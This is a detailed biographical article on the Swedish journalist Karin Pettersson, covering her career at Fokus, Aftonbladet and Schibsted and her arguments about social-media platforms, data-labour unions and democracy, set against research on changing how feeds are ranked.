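# Karin Pettersson: Swedish political journalist and culture editor of Aftonbladet

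## From economics and party politics to Aftonbladet's editorial page

Karin Pettersson (born 14 January 1975 in Enskede, Stockholm) is a Swedish journalist and the culture editor of Aftonbladet, a daily newspaper with a Social Democratic editorial line. Swedish culture sections publish political essays and debate as well as reviews. Before becoming culture editor, Pettersson worked at a ministry, a news magazine, a party headquarters, Aftonbladet's editorial page and the media group that owns most of the paper.

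| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Before Fokus (years unknown) | Political adviser, Ministry of Finance |
| 2005 to November 2009 | Co-founder and editor-in-chief of the news magazine Fokus |
| From November 2009 | Communications director, Social Democratic Party |
| October 2010 to the turn of 2017 and 2018 | Political editor of Aftonbladet |
| 2018 to 2019 | Director of public policy, Schibsted |
| Since 2020 | Culture editor of Aftonbladet |

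The firmest of these dates is November 2009, because the career magazine Shortcut printed it only months afterwards in *Framtidens kvinnliga ledare 2010* (2010), a list of 75 young women in leading positions that ranked Pettersson 22nd. The dates from October 2010 onwards come from Wikipedia's *Karin Pettersson*, which takes the Aftonbladet years from a Jaipur Literature Festival page and has her leaving the editorial page in January 2018. *Schibsted Executive, Former Aftonbladet Editor Elected New Chairwoman* (2018), published by the international trade body World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA), dates her appointment at Schibsted to December 2017. The two dates can both be right if she got the new job in December and started it in the new year. She was still culture editor in November 2026, when Hanna Lundquist's *SR börjar betygsätta kulturen*, in the journalists' trade paper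 Journalisten, reported her reaction to a rival's new system of review grades.

### Who owns Aftonbladet, and who picks its political editor

Lars Johan Hierta founded Aftonbladet in 1830 as a liberal and often oppositional paper. It drifted towards conservatism under Harald Sohlman, its editor from 1890 to 1921, and changed direction several more times under the Kreuger family, who took control in 1929. During the Second World War it had pro-German journalists on its staff and supported Germany. Its Social Democratic line dates from October 1956, when Torsten Kreuger sold the paper to LO, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation. The Liberal and Centre parties had also shown interest.

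By the early 1990s Aftonbladet was in financial trouble, and in May 1996 the Scandinavian media group Schibsted bought 49.9 per cent, leaving the unions a bare majority. Schibsted bought another 41 per cent in June 2009, shortly after the announcement that Aftonbladet would join the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, the employers' organisation and so LO's natural opponent. Since then Schibsted has owned 91 per cent of the paper and LO 9 per cent.

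But LO kept the right to appoint the political editor (*politisk chefredaktör*), who heads the editorial page and is responsible for the paper's opinions but not its news. The owner of nine-tenths of the shares therefore does not choose who decides Aftonbladet's editorial positions. When Pettersson took the post in October 2010, sixteen months after the second sale, the choice belonged to LO. Her biographical notes leave out LO's role, which gave the job a political mandate as well as a journalistic one.

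The news side has its own chief, who is much closer to Schibsted. Lotta Folcker, who took over in the spring of 2024, was editor-in-chief, chief executive and legally responsible publisher, and the job also included a seat in Schibsted's group management, as the chair of the paper's union branch pointed out in Journalisten's *Lotta Folcker slutar som publisher på Aftonbladet*. Folcker resigned on 22 October 2026, and the managing editor, Karin Schmidt, became acting publisher. Under Swedish law the responsible publisher is liable for everything in the paper, including opinion, so the division of labour determines who forms the opinions but leaves liability for them with the publisher. The culture section also has its own editor and, at Aftonbladet, a reputation for a strident left-wing stance.

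Other Swedish papers have also kept their political affiliation under an owner with a different one. When the liberal Västerbottens-Kuriren bought into the Social Democratic Västerbottens Folkblad, the chair of the Social Democrats in Skellefteå, Christer Forsell, admitted he was somewhat worried but thought shared ownership need not mean much. Everyone the newly bought papers quoted in the first days told reporters they expected the content to stay the same.

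### Economics, a student newspaper and the Ministry of Finance

Pettersson's interest in politics began at school, where she chaired the pupils' council, according to Shortcut. She studied economics at university. The fullest account of those years, though brief, is in *Journalist Karin Pettersson on Disrupted Discourse in the Media Landscape*, published by Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center. Its author, Rachel Favors, was a student covering a lecture Pettersson gave in New Hampshire on 15 May 2017. In an early summer internship, Pettersson wrote about macroeconomics.

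Pettersson did not at first plan to become a journalist. She says she changed her mind after the student newspaper broke a big story about a campus scandal and an administrator reprimanded the paper for supposedly showing the university in a bad light. She took the episode as a lesson in what journalism could do to people in authority. The story rests on her word alone. Favors does not name the university, give the year or say what the scandal was, and the shorter notes on Pettersson from other organisations do not mention her education.

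Her time in government is almost as hard to date. Shortcut lists her as a *politiskt sakkunnig* (a political adviser, not a civil servant) at the Ministry of Finance, and also mentions a United Nations internship and some work as a programme presenter, all without years. The adviser's job can be dated roughly, because Favors places it before Pettersson's full entry into journalism, and Fokus began publishing in December 2005. The Social Democrats governed Sweden without a break from 1994 to 2006, so the ministers she advised were almost certainly Social Democrats.

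### Fokus, 2005 to 2009

Pettersson founded Fokus with Martin Ahlquist, Martin Ådahl and Lars Grafström. (An author's note in Social Europe's *Karin Pettersson* names only her as founder.) The four wanted a Swedish counterpart to Time or Newsweek, and they asked Johan Björkman to fund it. Björkman, a former editor of the business weekly Veckans Affärer, by then chaired Nordstjernan, the Ax:son Johnson family's investment company. He took a good deal of persuading. In mid-2005 the founders and their backers set up the company FPG Media and started hiring. The first issue came out on 2 December 2005, with Pettersson as editor-in-chief.

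Most analysts liked the idea of Fokus but expected it to fail. They argued that Sweden was too small for a weekly news magazine, that the daily papers were already strong, and that the educated readers Fokus wanted could read the English-language magazines instead. They were wrong about readers, since circulation rose almost every year until 2012, but their doubts about money were more justified. The magazine lost an estimated 88 million kronor between 2005 and 2012, and it survived because the Ax:son Johnson family was willing to keep covering the losses from the rest of its business. Pettersson edited Fokus for about half of that period.

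The magazine took no side between left and right, although it professed humanism, internationalism and rationalism. The job stands out in her career because she had advised a Social Democratic government, while the magazine was politically unaligned and funded by one of Sweden's best-known business families. Under her it covered politics and economics at length, ran long interviews and portraits, and published an annual list of the most powerful people in Sweden. In 2007 the staff built a wiki, Makthavare.se, to support that list.

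In May 2007 the Swedish Publicists' Association gave Fokus its grand prize for reviving long-form journalism. The jury singled out the magazine's coverage of the political affairs around the 2006 election, when it emerged that Liberal Party workers had broken into the Social Democrats' internal computer network. Pettersson's later hosts and employers credit Fokus with "one of Sweden's most prestigious awards for reinventing political journalism" without naming the award. They very probably mean this prize, since Fokus won it during her editorship and the citation fits their description. Fokus journalists won other prizes in those years, but as individuals. The Swedish Magazine Publishers Association, for example, made Torbjörn Nilsson journalist of the year in 2006 for his political writing.

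### An election year at party headquarters

In November 2009 Pettersson left Fokus, which passed to Ahlquist, and became communications director of the Social Democrats, then in opposition and less than a year from an election. She described it to Shortcut as a dream job, above all in an election year. Asked where she would be in ten years, she guessed at something she enjoyed, preferably in charge of other people, with plenty of time to read, write and take part in politics. (Ten years later she became a culture editor, so this was not a bad guess.)

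The dream job did not last long. The Social Democrats lost the election of September 2010, and the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist, anti-immigration party, entered parliament for the first time. By October Pettersson was political editor of Aftonbladet. In under a year she had moved from an unaligned magazine to the Social Democrats' staff, then to an editorial page that supports the party but is supposed to judge it independently.

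Pettersson's moves between politics and journalism are fairly ordinary for Aftonbladet's editorial page, though she has called her career "unusual" because of them. Anders Lindberg, who joined the page as an editorial writer in the same year and succeeded her as political editor in 2018, had been a political adviser to the foreign minister, had worked for the Social Democrats on the parliamentary defence committee, and had been an official of the party's executive committee, according to WEXFO's speaker profile, *Anders Lindberg*. His degrees are in law and intellectual history and hers is in economics, but they took much the same route from the party to the editorial page. Readers could reasonably expect both editors to know the party from inside, and also wonder how hard they would be on former colleagues.

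### Political editor, 2010 to the turn of 2017 and 2018

Published summaries of Pettersson's seven years as political editor cover her results rather than her positions, so only the editorials themselves can show how hard she was on the Social Democrats. None of the summaries cites an editorial by title or reports a quarrel with the party leadership or a reply from a critic. Given her party background and the paper's line, she probably supported the Social Democrats, but that doesn't show where she broke with them.

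Her interest in the Sweden Democrats and similar parties is better documented. At Dartmouth in 2017, while still political editor, she described the strategies of right-wing populists as the "big story in European politics". She attributed her interest to her own origins on the left and to long observation of these movements, particularly their policies and their attempts to build their own media networks. By then she had taken leave for a Harvard fellowship to study the subject. Her remarks and the fellowship show that she was preoccupied with these movements and hostile to them, but they don't show what she wrote when the Sweden Democrats first took their seats or when they more than doubled their vote in 2014.

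She also told the Dartmouth students how to make a name in opinion journalism. She said young journalists should start using Twitter and other social media early, find their own voice before joining an organisation, and specialise in something other people did not know.

Accounts of her editorship credit her with quadrupling the editorial page's readership, starting "a new digital brand for editorial journalism online", and winning the European Newspaper Award for a series about Roma people in Stockholm. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center listed all three achievements when it introduced her as an incoming fellow. Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center repeated them in nearly the same words in May 2017, as did WAN-IFRA in March 2018. The three accounts therefore amount to one source, and biographical paragraphs of this kind usually come from the person they describe.

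The readership claim is the hardest of them to assess. It comes with no starting year, no number of readers and no definition of "reader", which could mean a website visitor, a page view or a person in a survey. Growth on that scale cannot have come from print, because Aftonbladet's daily sales fell from about 310,900 copies in 2010 to 154,900 in 2014, during the years when the editorial page's readership is supposed to have multiplied.

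A fourfold rise in the editorial page's readership is quite believable online. Aftonbladet had been on the web since 1994, with most of its news free to read, and its site was among the most visited in Sweden. The editorial page had been read mostly in print, so its online readership could have started from a low base. In the same years, Facebook and Twitter began to send large numbers of people straight to single articles. If the new readers came from there, some of the credit belongs to the platforms and some to the general move online. A fair test would compare the editorial page with the rest of the site over the same period. If the whole site's readership had tripled, a fourfold rise for the editorial page would be a modest success. The note for Pettersson's fellowship already included the claim, so the growth must have happened in her first six years or so.

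None of the three accounts names the digital brand or gives its launch date, so it is unclear how many people read it or whether it continued after her editorship. The information about the Roma series is slightly more reliable because a jury awarded it a prize, but the accounts omit the series title, the year and the prize category. Pettersson's role is also unclear, since "won" could mean that she wrote the series, commissioned it or shared a byline. The series is assumed to have run in Aftonbladet only because the sentence about it directly follows the one about her work at the paper.

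In May 2017 she expected to return to the editorial page after Harvard with new ideas for improving opinion journalism. By the end of the year Schibsted had hired her as its director of public policy instead, and Lindberg took over the page.

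## The Harvard fellowship and her argument about platforms and democracy

Pettersson spent the 2016-2017 academic year at Harvard as the Nieman-Berkman Klein Fellow in Journalism Innovation. The Nieman Foundation, which has brought journalists to Harvard for a year of study since 1938, runs the fellowship with the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society. The fellowship is meant to produce new ideas for good journalism in the digital age. Some biographical notes date it to 2016 and others to 2017, probably because Nieman names each class after the year it finishes. The Harvard Gazette reported in *Nieman Foundation announces new fellows in class of 2017* (2016) that the class would start that autumn, and the Nieman Foundation's brochure lists Pettersson under "2016-2017 Nieman Fellows".

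According to the Berkman Klein Center, she planned to research how far-right and racist movements find an audience through digital platforms and how their success there affects traditional media. She became interested in the fellowship because of a large Harvard project on the American election, which examined how right-wing media influence mainstream debate.

Pettersson seems to have produced talks and articles during the year rather than a study. According to the Nieman Foundation's *2017 Annual Report*, which describes some of the fellows' activities, she led a discussion with Peter Wolodarski, editor-in-chief of the Stockholm daily Dagens Nyheter, about what journalists elsewhere could learn from Scandinavia. She also moderated a talk on free speech by the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman and joined a seminar on covering the Trump administration from an international perspective.

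On 18 February 2017, Donald Trump gave Pettersson a Swedish example of her research subject when he referred to "what's happening last night in Sweden" at a rally in Florida. He had just watched a Fox News segment that blamed refugees for a crime wave there. In Nieman Reports' *Sweden, Trump, and Reality*, Pettersson explained how such a story could reach a president. The Sweden Democrats had spent years building outlets that look like news but leave out whatever does not fit their message. Far-right movements in other countries learn from them and spread the same picture, and Russia shares their aim of weakening liberal democracy. When rioting broke out days later in Rinkeby, a poor Stockholm suburb, it became international news only because Trump had just talked about Sweden.

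She had good grounds for denying the crime wave. Homicide rates were no higher than before the refugees came, and the two policemen in the segment said the filmmaker had twisted their words. But she showed only that the segment resembled Swedish far-right propaganda, not that the propaganda was its source.

In a lecture at Dartmouth on 15 May 2017, she said that a transformation of the media and the rise of right-wing populism had coincided in Europe and the United States, and that together they had exposed weaknesses in the press and in democracy. She also discussed how journalists and citizens could respond. The account from Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center does not include her suggestions, but her later columns contain some.

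### From propaganda to algorithms

In February 2017 Pettersson had written mostly about the people who make propaganda, but by October she had changed her mind about the main danger. In an Aftonbladet column, translated as *Facebook Makes Money from Your Anger* (2017), she quoted Samantha Bradshaw of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that propaganda was neither new nor dangerous on its own and that the real problem was the algorithms.

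In Pettersson's account, people who like, share or comment on a post give Facebook data about themselves, which it uses to sell advertising aimed at them. Facebook therefore earns more when people react more, and its algorithms learn which posts provoke strong emotions. Racism and feminism do well for that reason. She called the result a *vredesmaskin*, a rage machine, and insisted that it was a business model and not a product of ill will.

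Her evidence was weaker than her explanation. She had typed the beginning of a question about Muslims into Google, and seven of the eight suggested endings were hostile. But search suggestions partly reflect what other people have typed, so they may show existing prejudice as much as prejudice Google created. They are also weak evidence about Facebook, which ranks posts in a feed. Her complaint about Swedish politicians was more concrete. She said they gave Facebook special discounts on data centres in Luleå and otherwise appeared to have no opinion about the company.

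Pettersson developed the argument in five columns that the online magazine Social Europe published jointly with IPS Journal between April and November 2019. Social Europe's list of her articles has nothing between an essay of February 2017 and the April 2019 column, though some accounts date the series from 2018. For most or all of the period in which the columns appeared, she was director of public policy at Schibsted, which competes with Google and Facebook for advertising.

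### Data as the product of labour

*Without Social Democracy, Capitalism Will Eat Itself* (Social Europe, 2017), an essay from Pettersson's Harvard year, helps to explain where the series starts. In it, she argued that post-war prosperity had depended on a balance between labour and capital. She also argued that trade unions lost much of their strength as a counterweight when workers moved from factories to services, and two years later she was considering a new kind of union.

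*Can data-labour unions break the monopoly capture of data?* (2019) opens at a trade-union seminar in Stockholm, where a representative of Google asked how the company could help. The union leader was happy with Google because it had agreed to follow the Swedish model of collective bargaining. Pettersson thought this missed the point, because Google can afford to treat its few employees well when much of its value comes from data that millions of other people supply for free.

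Pettersson's argument starts from the fact that Google and Facebook employ few people for the money they make. *We All Work for Facebook* (Longreads, 2019) cites a New York Times analysis that put Facebook's profit at just under $635,000 per employee. Pettersson argued that search engines and news feeds look free, but users give up data in exchange, from which Google and Facebook together made $135 billion in advertising revenue in 2017. If those data are a product of labour, she reasoned, some of the money should go back to the people who produced them. No single user can demand it, because one person's data are worth nothing on their own. In her view, users therefore have to pool their data and bargain together, as industrial workers learned to do with their labour.

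A data-labour union would control a platform's access to its members' data, so it could call a strike by cutting off the supply. Pettersson hoped that Europe's new data protection rules would be a first step, if only because they would show users how little power they had.

Her main example only partly fits this argument. Uber drivers had gone to court for access to the data behind their ratings and assignments so that they could contest being thrown off the app. But drivers already work for Uber in the ordinary sense, and their ratings are quite different from a holiday photograph on Facebook. The drivers were also asking for information, not a share of the revenue, as Pettersson acknowledged.

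The idea came from *Who Owns the Future?*, a 2013 book by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer. Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors turned it into a five-page economics paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes the big platforms as monopsonists, meaning buyers with so little competition that they can hold down the price of what they buy. Monopsonists also buy less than they would in a competitive market. On this view, users supply less and worse data than they would if they were paid, which hurts the economy as well as the users.

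In a summary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl added that data unions could certify data quality as well as strike, and suggested a "minimum data wage". Eric Posner, a law professor who wrote the 2018 book *Radical Markets* with Weyl, explained in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor* why users had not already asked for money. He compared them with American student athletes, who do very valuable work for little pay because tradition holds that they are not workers.

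### What one user's data might earn

The main objection is that each user would get little money. A rough calculation from Pettersson's own figures divides the $135 billion by the 2.3 billion monthly users she gives for Facebook in another column, which yields about $59 per user per year, or just under $5 a month. That is revenue, before Google and Facebook have paid their costs. If a union won a third of it, which would be a remarkable result, each member would get about $20 a year.

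The estimate is crude because the user count is from 2019 and the revenue from 2017, Google has users who are not on Facebook, and advertisers pay more to reach an American than the average user worldwide. Weyl's estimate is much higher. NPR's Stacey Vanek Smith reported it as roughly $1,000 a year for most people. Paying that to each of about 250 million American adults would cost $250 billion, nearly twice what Google and Facebook earned from advertising worldwide in 2017. Weyl must therefore be assuming that many more companies would pay, or that data will become much more valuable as artificial intelligence takes over more work. Such a rise in the value of data is a serious possibility, and it is much of the reason Lanier and Weyl made the proposal.

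Even $59 is probably too high a price for a user's data, since part of it pays for attention. If a user stays on Facebook but withholds personal data, the company can still show advertisements and guess the user's tastes from similar people. Facebook therefore loses almost nothing when one person refuses to share data, which Pettersson conceded and used as an argument for a union.

Pooling helps, but a data union would have a harder time than an industrial one. If a tenth of all users went on strike, the platform could still learn from the other nine-tenths and from everything it had already collected. The Economist raised a different difficulty in an article that Strategic Study India (2018) reposted. Data are "non-rival", so one person's use does not prevent another's, and society gains when more people use them. A price would discourage some of that use.

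The case for data unions looks better if they seek power rather than income. A union that won access to ratings, or a say in what a platform may collect, could matter a good deal to people who wouldn't care much about $20 a year.

### Markets, business models and democracy

Pettersson turned from wealth to democracy in *The trilemma of Big Tech*, published on 7 May 2019. She modelled her argument on the economist Dani Rodrik's trilemma, in which a country can fully combine any two of hyperglobalisation, democratic politics and national sovereignty, but not all three. Her three elements are democracy, market domination by a few platforms, and business models that "optimise for anger and junk".

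Pettersson argued that democracy needs informed citizens and more than one source of information. Advertising works against this because it requires platforms to hold people's attention and collect as much data as possible, which rewards surveillance and provocative material. Google and Facebook had also bought up competitors and taken the advertising money that used to pay for local news, so their choices determined what most people saw. She thought either the advertising model or this concentration of power would be tolerable alone, but that the combination was lethal to democracy.

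A government can therefore either break up the dominant companies, as Elizabeth Warren proposed while seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, or leave them large and make them change how they select content. For the second option, Pettersson drew on a declaration by Reporters without Borders, which would oblige platforms to promote a diversity of ideas and let users choose between different ways of ranking information. She asked how to carry any of this out and answered "I'm not sure", but she rejected the idea that it was too complicated.

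The comparison with Rodrik makes Pettersson's argument look slightly stronger than it is. Rodrik's dilemma is hard because many people want all three of his goods. Hardly anyone outside the companies wants domination or junk, so Pettersson is in effect claiming that removing either one would protect democracy.

That claim is weakest when applied to breaking up the platforms. Five companies competing for the same attention might try harder to provoke people than two with little competition, and a user who saw rage on five small platforms might not be better informed. Pettersson asserted that small platforms would do no serious damage but gave no evidence. Changing how platforms rank content addresses the harm more directly, and researchers have since tested such changes.

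### Rage, monopoly and ownership

Pettersson came closest to setting out a political programme in *Politics in the age of data* (2 September 2019). She addressed it to progressive parties, which she thought did not understand the forces changing politics, and gave them three problems to solve.

The American right-wing strategist Steve Bannon often argued that politics follows culture. Pettersson added that politics now follows technology, since platforms determine which emotions, such as rage, spread. She took seriously the objection that racism is old and that inequality and globalisation also drive votes to the far right. In reply, she relied on the political scientist Cas Mudde, among others. Mudde attributes the far right's success less to growing demand for its ideas than to parties that supply them when immigration dominates debate. On this account, platforms matter because they help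 keep immigration at the top of the agenda, and other parties then start to copy the far right.

Pettersson was also concerned about monopoly. Digital markets favour companies that are already large, because each new user makes a service more useful to the others and provides more data to improve it. Weak antitrust enforcement in the United States had let the biggest companies keep growing. Pettersson wanted progressives to defend and extend the work of Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner. She valued Vestager's insistence on consumers' right to choose more than the fines on Google and Apple.

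But competition policy would not settle who owns data, and Pettersson offered two answers to that question. Society could treat data as labour and pay the people who produce them, or treat them as public infrastructure, as Barcelona had tried with a "data commons" open to everyone for innovation. The two conflict, because a union can bargain only if it can withhold the data that a commons would give away. Pettersson did not choose between them, but she asked progressives to make ownership a central political question, and Europe to decide who should control the data it needs to catch up with the United States and China.

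She was most certain about the rage machine, and thought its political effects "much more severe than has been appreciated", but her column proposes no specific remedy for it.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

A large experiment during the 2024 American election lets us check part of that claim. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. They left 2,729 with the platforms' normal ranking as a control group and randomly assigned the rest to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months.

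Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both sides, and the last added news from 95 credible outlets.

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Across all five alternatives it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change. The gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so this would undo two and a half years of that growth. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the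 news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

This supports Pettersson's basic point that ranking affects hostility, but not her view of how large the effect is. The effect might be larger if the platforms themselves made the change, as Stray and colleagues expect, because the extension did not reach people's phones and the people who write posts had no reason to adapt. But the experiment compared today's feeds with deliberately improved ones, so it cannot show how much hostility platforms have added to society. It also measured feelings between American parties, while Pettersson was writing mostly about hatred of immigrants and votes for the European far right.

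Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram pose a problem for her argument. When researchers replaced users' engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, polarisation did not change.

A shorter study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), changed the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. People who saw more posts full of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules cooled towards the other party by about 2.5 degrees, and people who saw fewer warmed by about 2.1. Seeing more of these posts also made people angrier while scrolling, and seeing fewer made them less angry, by about 5 points out of 100, but the difference was gone in the survey after the experiment.

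It is less clear whether platforms profit from anger. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which toxic or hostile posts attracted more engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts did better than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. In the six-month experiment, people with the improved feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences.

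If those numbers are right, a platform could reduce hostility without losing much of the time users spend on it. That would weaken Pettersson's claim that rage is built into the business model. It would also support the second way out of her trilemma, since it suggests that regulators could ask for better ranking without ruining the companies.

### Political lies and advice to journalists

Pettersson made a specific proposal in *Is it time to ban political advertising on Facebook?* (15 October 2019). Trump's campaign had run a Facebook advertisement containing a debunked claim about Joe Biden and Ukraine, and Facebook had decided not to fact-check politicians, citing free expression. Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who now spoke for the company, compared Facebook to the people who prepare a tennis court but don't play on it. Pettersson replied that those people should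 at least make sure neither player brings a machine gun.

She objected to politicians paying to target voters with lies. A politician who lies in a speech can expect journalists and opponents to hear it and answer, but a campaign that buys advertisements for narrow groups of voters can show each group a different lie, and Facebook earns money from every one. She also thought the policy was far from neutral, because provocative advertisements reach more people and so favour candidates who are willing to lie. She concluded that "maybe" it was time to ban political advertising on social media.

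A ban would have dealt with the targeting and Facebook's income from it, but not with ordinary posts, which spread without payment and which she had blamed for the rage machine a month earlier. It might also have hurt new candidates, who often have few followers and need ads to reach voters.

*Five lessons for journalism in the age of rage*, the last column of the series, published on 25 November 2019, returns to the question she took to Harvard about how all this affects traditional media. Pettersson warned journalists against taking their stories from Twitter, where politicians and propagandists are over-represented and subjects everyone is already covering get the biggest reactions. In 2017 she had advised students to get on Twitter early to make their names, which is compatible with the later warning but takes a good deal of self-control to combine with it.

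She also told journalists not to become "useful idiots", using an example from the American researcher danah boyd. In 2010 Terry Jones, a Florida pastor with a congregation of about 50, threatened to burn the Qur'an. Bloggers wrote about the threat, the secretary of state condemned it, and the world's media followed. When Jones finally burned the book, news outlets covered it widely, and 12 people died in riots in Afghanistan. Pettersson asked whether the media needed to report such provocations at all. But once a secretary of state has responded, an editor who ignores the story is withholding something readers will hear about anyway. The decision matters most at the beginning, when it is hardest to know which provocations will spread.

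Her other lessons were to cover big technology companies as centres of power and not only as a technology story, to stay open to fair criticism while populists attack the press, and to get used to hatred. She meant by the last that threats against journalists were often politically motivated and would not go away, so editors should deal with the strain on their staff and set up proper security. Schibsted also printed the piece in its *Future Report 2020*, and it was republished from there in December 2019 as *Journalism in the age of rage*.

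## Public policy director at Schibsted

Pettersson was Schibsted's first director of public policy. A public policy director follows the laws that affect a company, works out what the company wants from those laws, and argues for it with politicians and officials. Schibsted had more than 7,000 employees and owned the biggest newspapers in Norway and Sweden. It competed with Google and Facebook for advertising and also used their services.

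The fullest account of the job is Wang's (2018) Nieman Lab interview with her, *What is a Scandinavian media company's first-ever director of public policy up against?* Pettersson said the group could not claim that Facebook was destroying democracy while letting its newspapers work closely with Facebook and depend on it for readers. Much of her work was therefore internal, finding out what the newspapers were doing with the platforms and bringing it into line with what Schibsted said in public.

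She set up two groups. The first was a sounding board of people who already worked on tax, competition, lobbying and media policy. The second brought together people from all the newspapers to discuss social media and check whether their practices were "even coherent". She had no formal procedure for settling such questions and hoped the newspapers would reach the same conclusions by themselves after enough discussion.

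Pettersson found less disagreement at Schibsted than she expected. A few years earlier, when companies like BuzzFeed were building their businesses on social media, people there had argued about whether to do the same. Brexit, Trump's election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, had made most of them more cautious. She had also talked to the company's leaders before accepting the post, and said she would probably have refused it had their views been very different from hers.

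At first she reported to the group's chief executive, Rolv Erik Ryssdal. His successor, Kristin Skogen Lund, put public policy under a new head of personnel and corporate affairs, who was due to start in early spring 2019 (Schibsted, 2018). Pettersson therefore probably reported directly to the chief executive for only about a year.

Pettersson did less lobbying in Brussels than her title suggests. LobbyFacts' *Schibsted ASA*, which compiles EU transparency data, lists no meetings in 2018 between the group and commissioners, their staff or the Commission's directors-general. The 2019 meetings all took place on 24 April, and their subjects included disinformation and the liability of platforms. Pettersson received a pass to the European Parliament that June. Schibsted had nine such meetings with the Commission in 2020, after she had left, but the Commission was then drafting its main laws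 on platforms, so any lobbyist would have been busier.

### Tax, monopoly and data protection

Pettersson argued that Google and Facebook earned a great deal from advertising in European countries but paid little tax there, which gave them an unfair advantage over Schibsted. She also argued that if such companies took over more of the economy, it would become harder to pay for "our ways of organizing our societies", by which she presumably meant the Scandinavian welfare state. The second argument is better for a public audience because it would hold even if Schibsted did not exist.

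Schibsted already held this position. In February 2018 the Norwegian parliament's finance committee held a hearing on whether to introduce a "Google tax" while waiting for an international agreement. Ryssdal and the group's chairman, Ole Jacob Sunde, appeared and asked politicians to level the playing field, according to the Tinius Trust's *It's a wrap* (2018), a review of the year by the foundation that is Schibsted's long-term owner.

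She complained that the platforms' monopoly power could stifle innovation and swallow small and medium-sized companies. She and her colleagues had been waiting for Margrethe Vestager's latest ruling against Google, in which the European Commission fined the company €4.34 billion in July 2018 for the conditions it imposed on makers of Android phones. The case was about how Google protected its search engine on phones, so the ruling could help newspapers only indirectly, by weakening the search business that competes with them for advertising.

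The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had applied since May 2018. Pettersson thought lawmakers had meant it to put Google and Facebook on a more equal footing with others who relied on digital advertising. She feared it would instead give Google more control, partly because of lobbying by Google and Facebook, though she said the outcome was still unclear. She did not explain how Google would gain control, but the usual reasoning is that people will consent to a service they use every day, and a company with many popular services can then use the data across all of them. A newspaper that sells advertising through a chain of outside firms finds it harder to get valid consent for each.

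She also said that people who used their new right to opt out still had "no proper counterforce" to the companies. She later proposed data-labour unions to fill this gap.

Two months after the interview, Pettersson and the journalist Martin Gelin published a book whose title means "The Internet Is Broken". It was nominated for the August Prize, Sweden's national book award. *Google, Facebook, and the Crisis of News and Democracy*, an excerpt from the book, describes a meeting in Stockholm in the autumn of 2017. Google's vice president for news, Richard Gingras, had come to promote a subscription service to media executives. Peter Wolodarski of Dagens Nyheter instead asked him when Google would remove YouTube videos that Nazis were using to harass journalists. Gingras replied that "the law is the law" and that Google could not judge what was real journalism.

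Gelin and Pettersson thought this answer overlooked that Swedish law permits a great deal and that the press restrains itself through a voluntary code of ethics. Propaganda sites that look like newspapers can ignore the code without breaking the law, and the platforms distribute them alongside real newspapers. Gelin and Pettersson therefore wanted lawmakers to step in, although they admitted that regulation is hard to get right. One of their examples was a German law that gave large platforms 24 hours to investigate complaints about illegal content, with fines of up to €50 million.

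### Platform money, advertising and traffic

Schibsted's board had decided that the group would not take project money from Google or Facebook, whether for interns or particular pieces of journalism. Pettersson could not rule out that some part of the company had accepted such money before she arrived. Schibsted would decide case by case on other kinds of cooperation, such as Google's subscription service.

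Google had given European media more than €200 million since 2013, according to *Google, the media patron* (2020), a study of the company's relations with the press. The first fund, in France, was meant to appease publishers who were calling for a tax on Google's advertising. That history gave Schibsted a good reason to decline Google's money, because a publisher that accepts it is in an awkward position when it asks parliament to tax the company.

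Refusing probably cost Schibsted little. Google's largest European programme had supported 662 projects by its close (Blecher, 2019, *Digital News Innovation Fund*). The DNI Fund's report lists 21 in Norway, worth €3.8 million, and 15 in Sweden, worth €2.8 million. That is an average of less than €200,000 per project, which would matter a lot to a small local paper but very little to a group of Schibsted's size.

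Schibsted still bought advertising on Facebook, for example to sell newspaper subscriptions, and got between 4 and 8 percent of its traffic from the site. Pettersson compared the platforms to banks, since a company can want stricter regulation of banks and still need an account.

The comparison works as a defence against the charge of hypocrisy, because buying a service from a company does not oblige anyone to approve of how that company is regulated. But it exaggerates how much Schibsted needed Facebook. Hardly any business can manage without a bank, whereas Schibsted could have lost every visit from Facebook and kept at least 92 percent of its traffic. Pettersson said that Schibsted's biggest newspapers had so many direct visitors that they never became fully dependent on social media. The comparison may suit Google better, because people use its search engine to find almost everything,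 but she gave no figure for traffic from Google.

Schibsted was fairly consistent by Pettersson's own standard, which was that its newspapers should not rely on the platforms or work very closely with them. Turning down gifts protected its newsrooms from feeling indebted, and because little of its traffic came from Facebook, a change to Facebook's algorithm could not do it much harm. But the policy did nothing to reduce Facebook's income, and Schibsted's advertising added to it. This is uncomfortable given Pettersson's belief that Facebook's advertising model rewarded anger.

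In the book, she and Gelin described Google's subscription service as part of an attempt to show goodwill to an industry whose business model Google had severely undermined. In the interview, she said Schibsted might cooperate on it. A subscription system is much closer to the newspapers' core business than a few advertisements on Facebook, so refusing grants while accepting Google's offer would have been difficult to explain.

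### Criticism from a competitor

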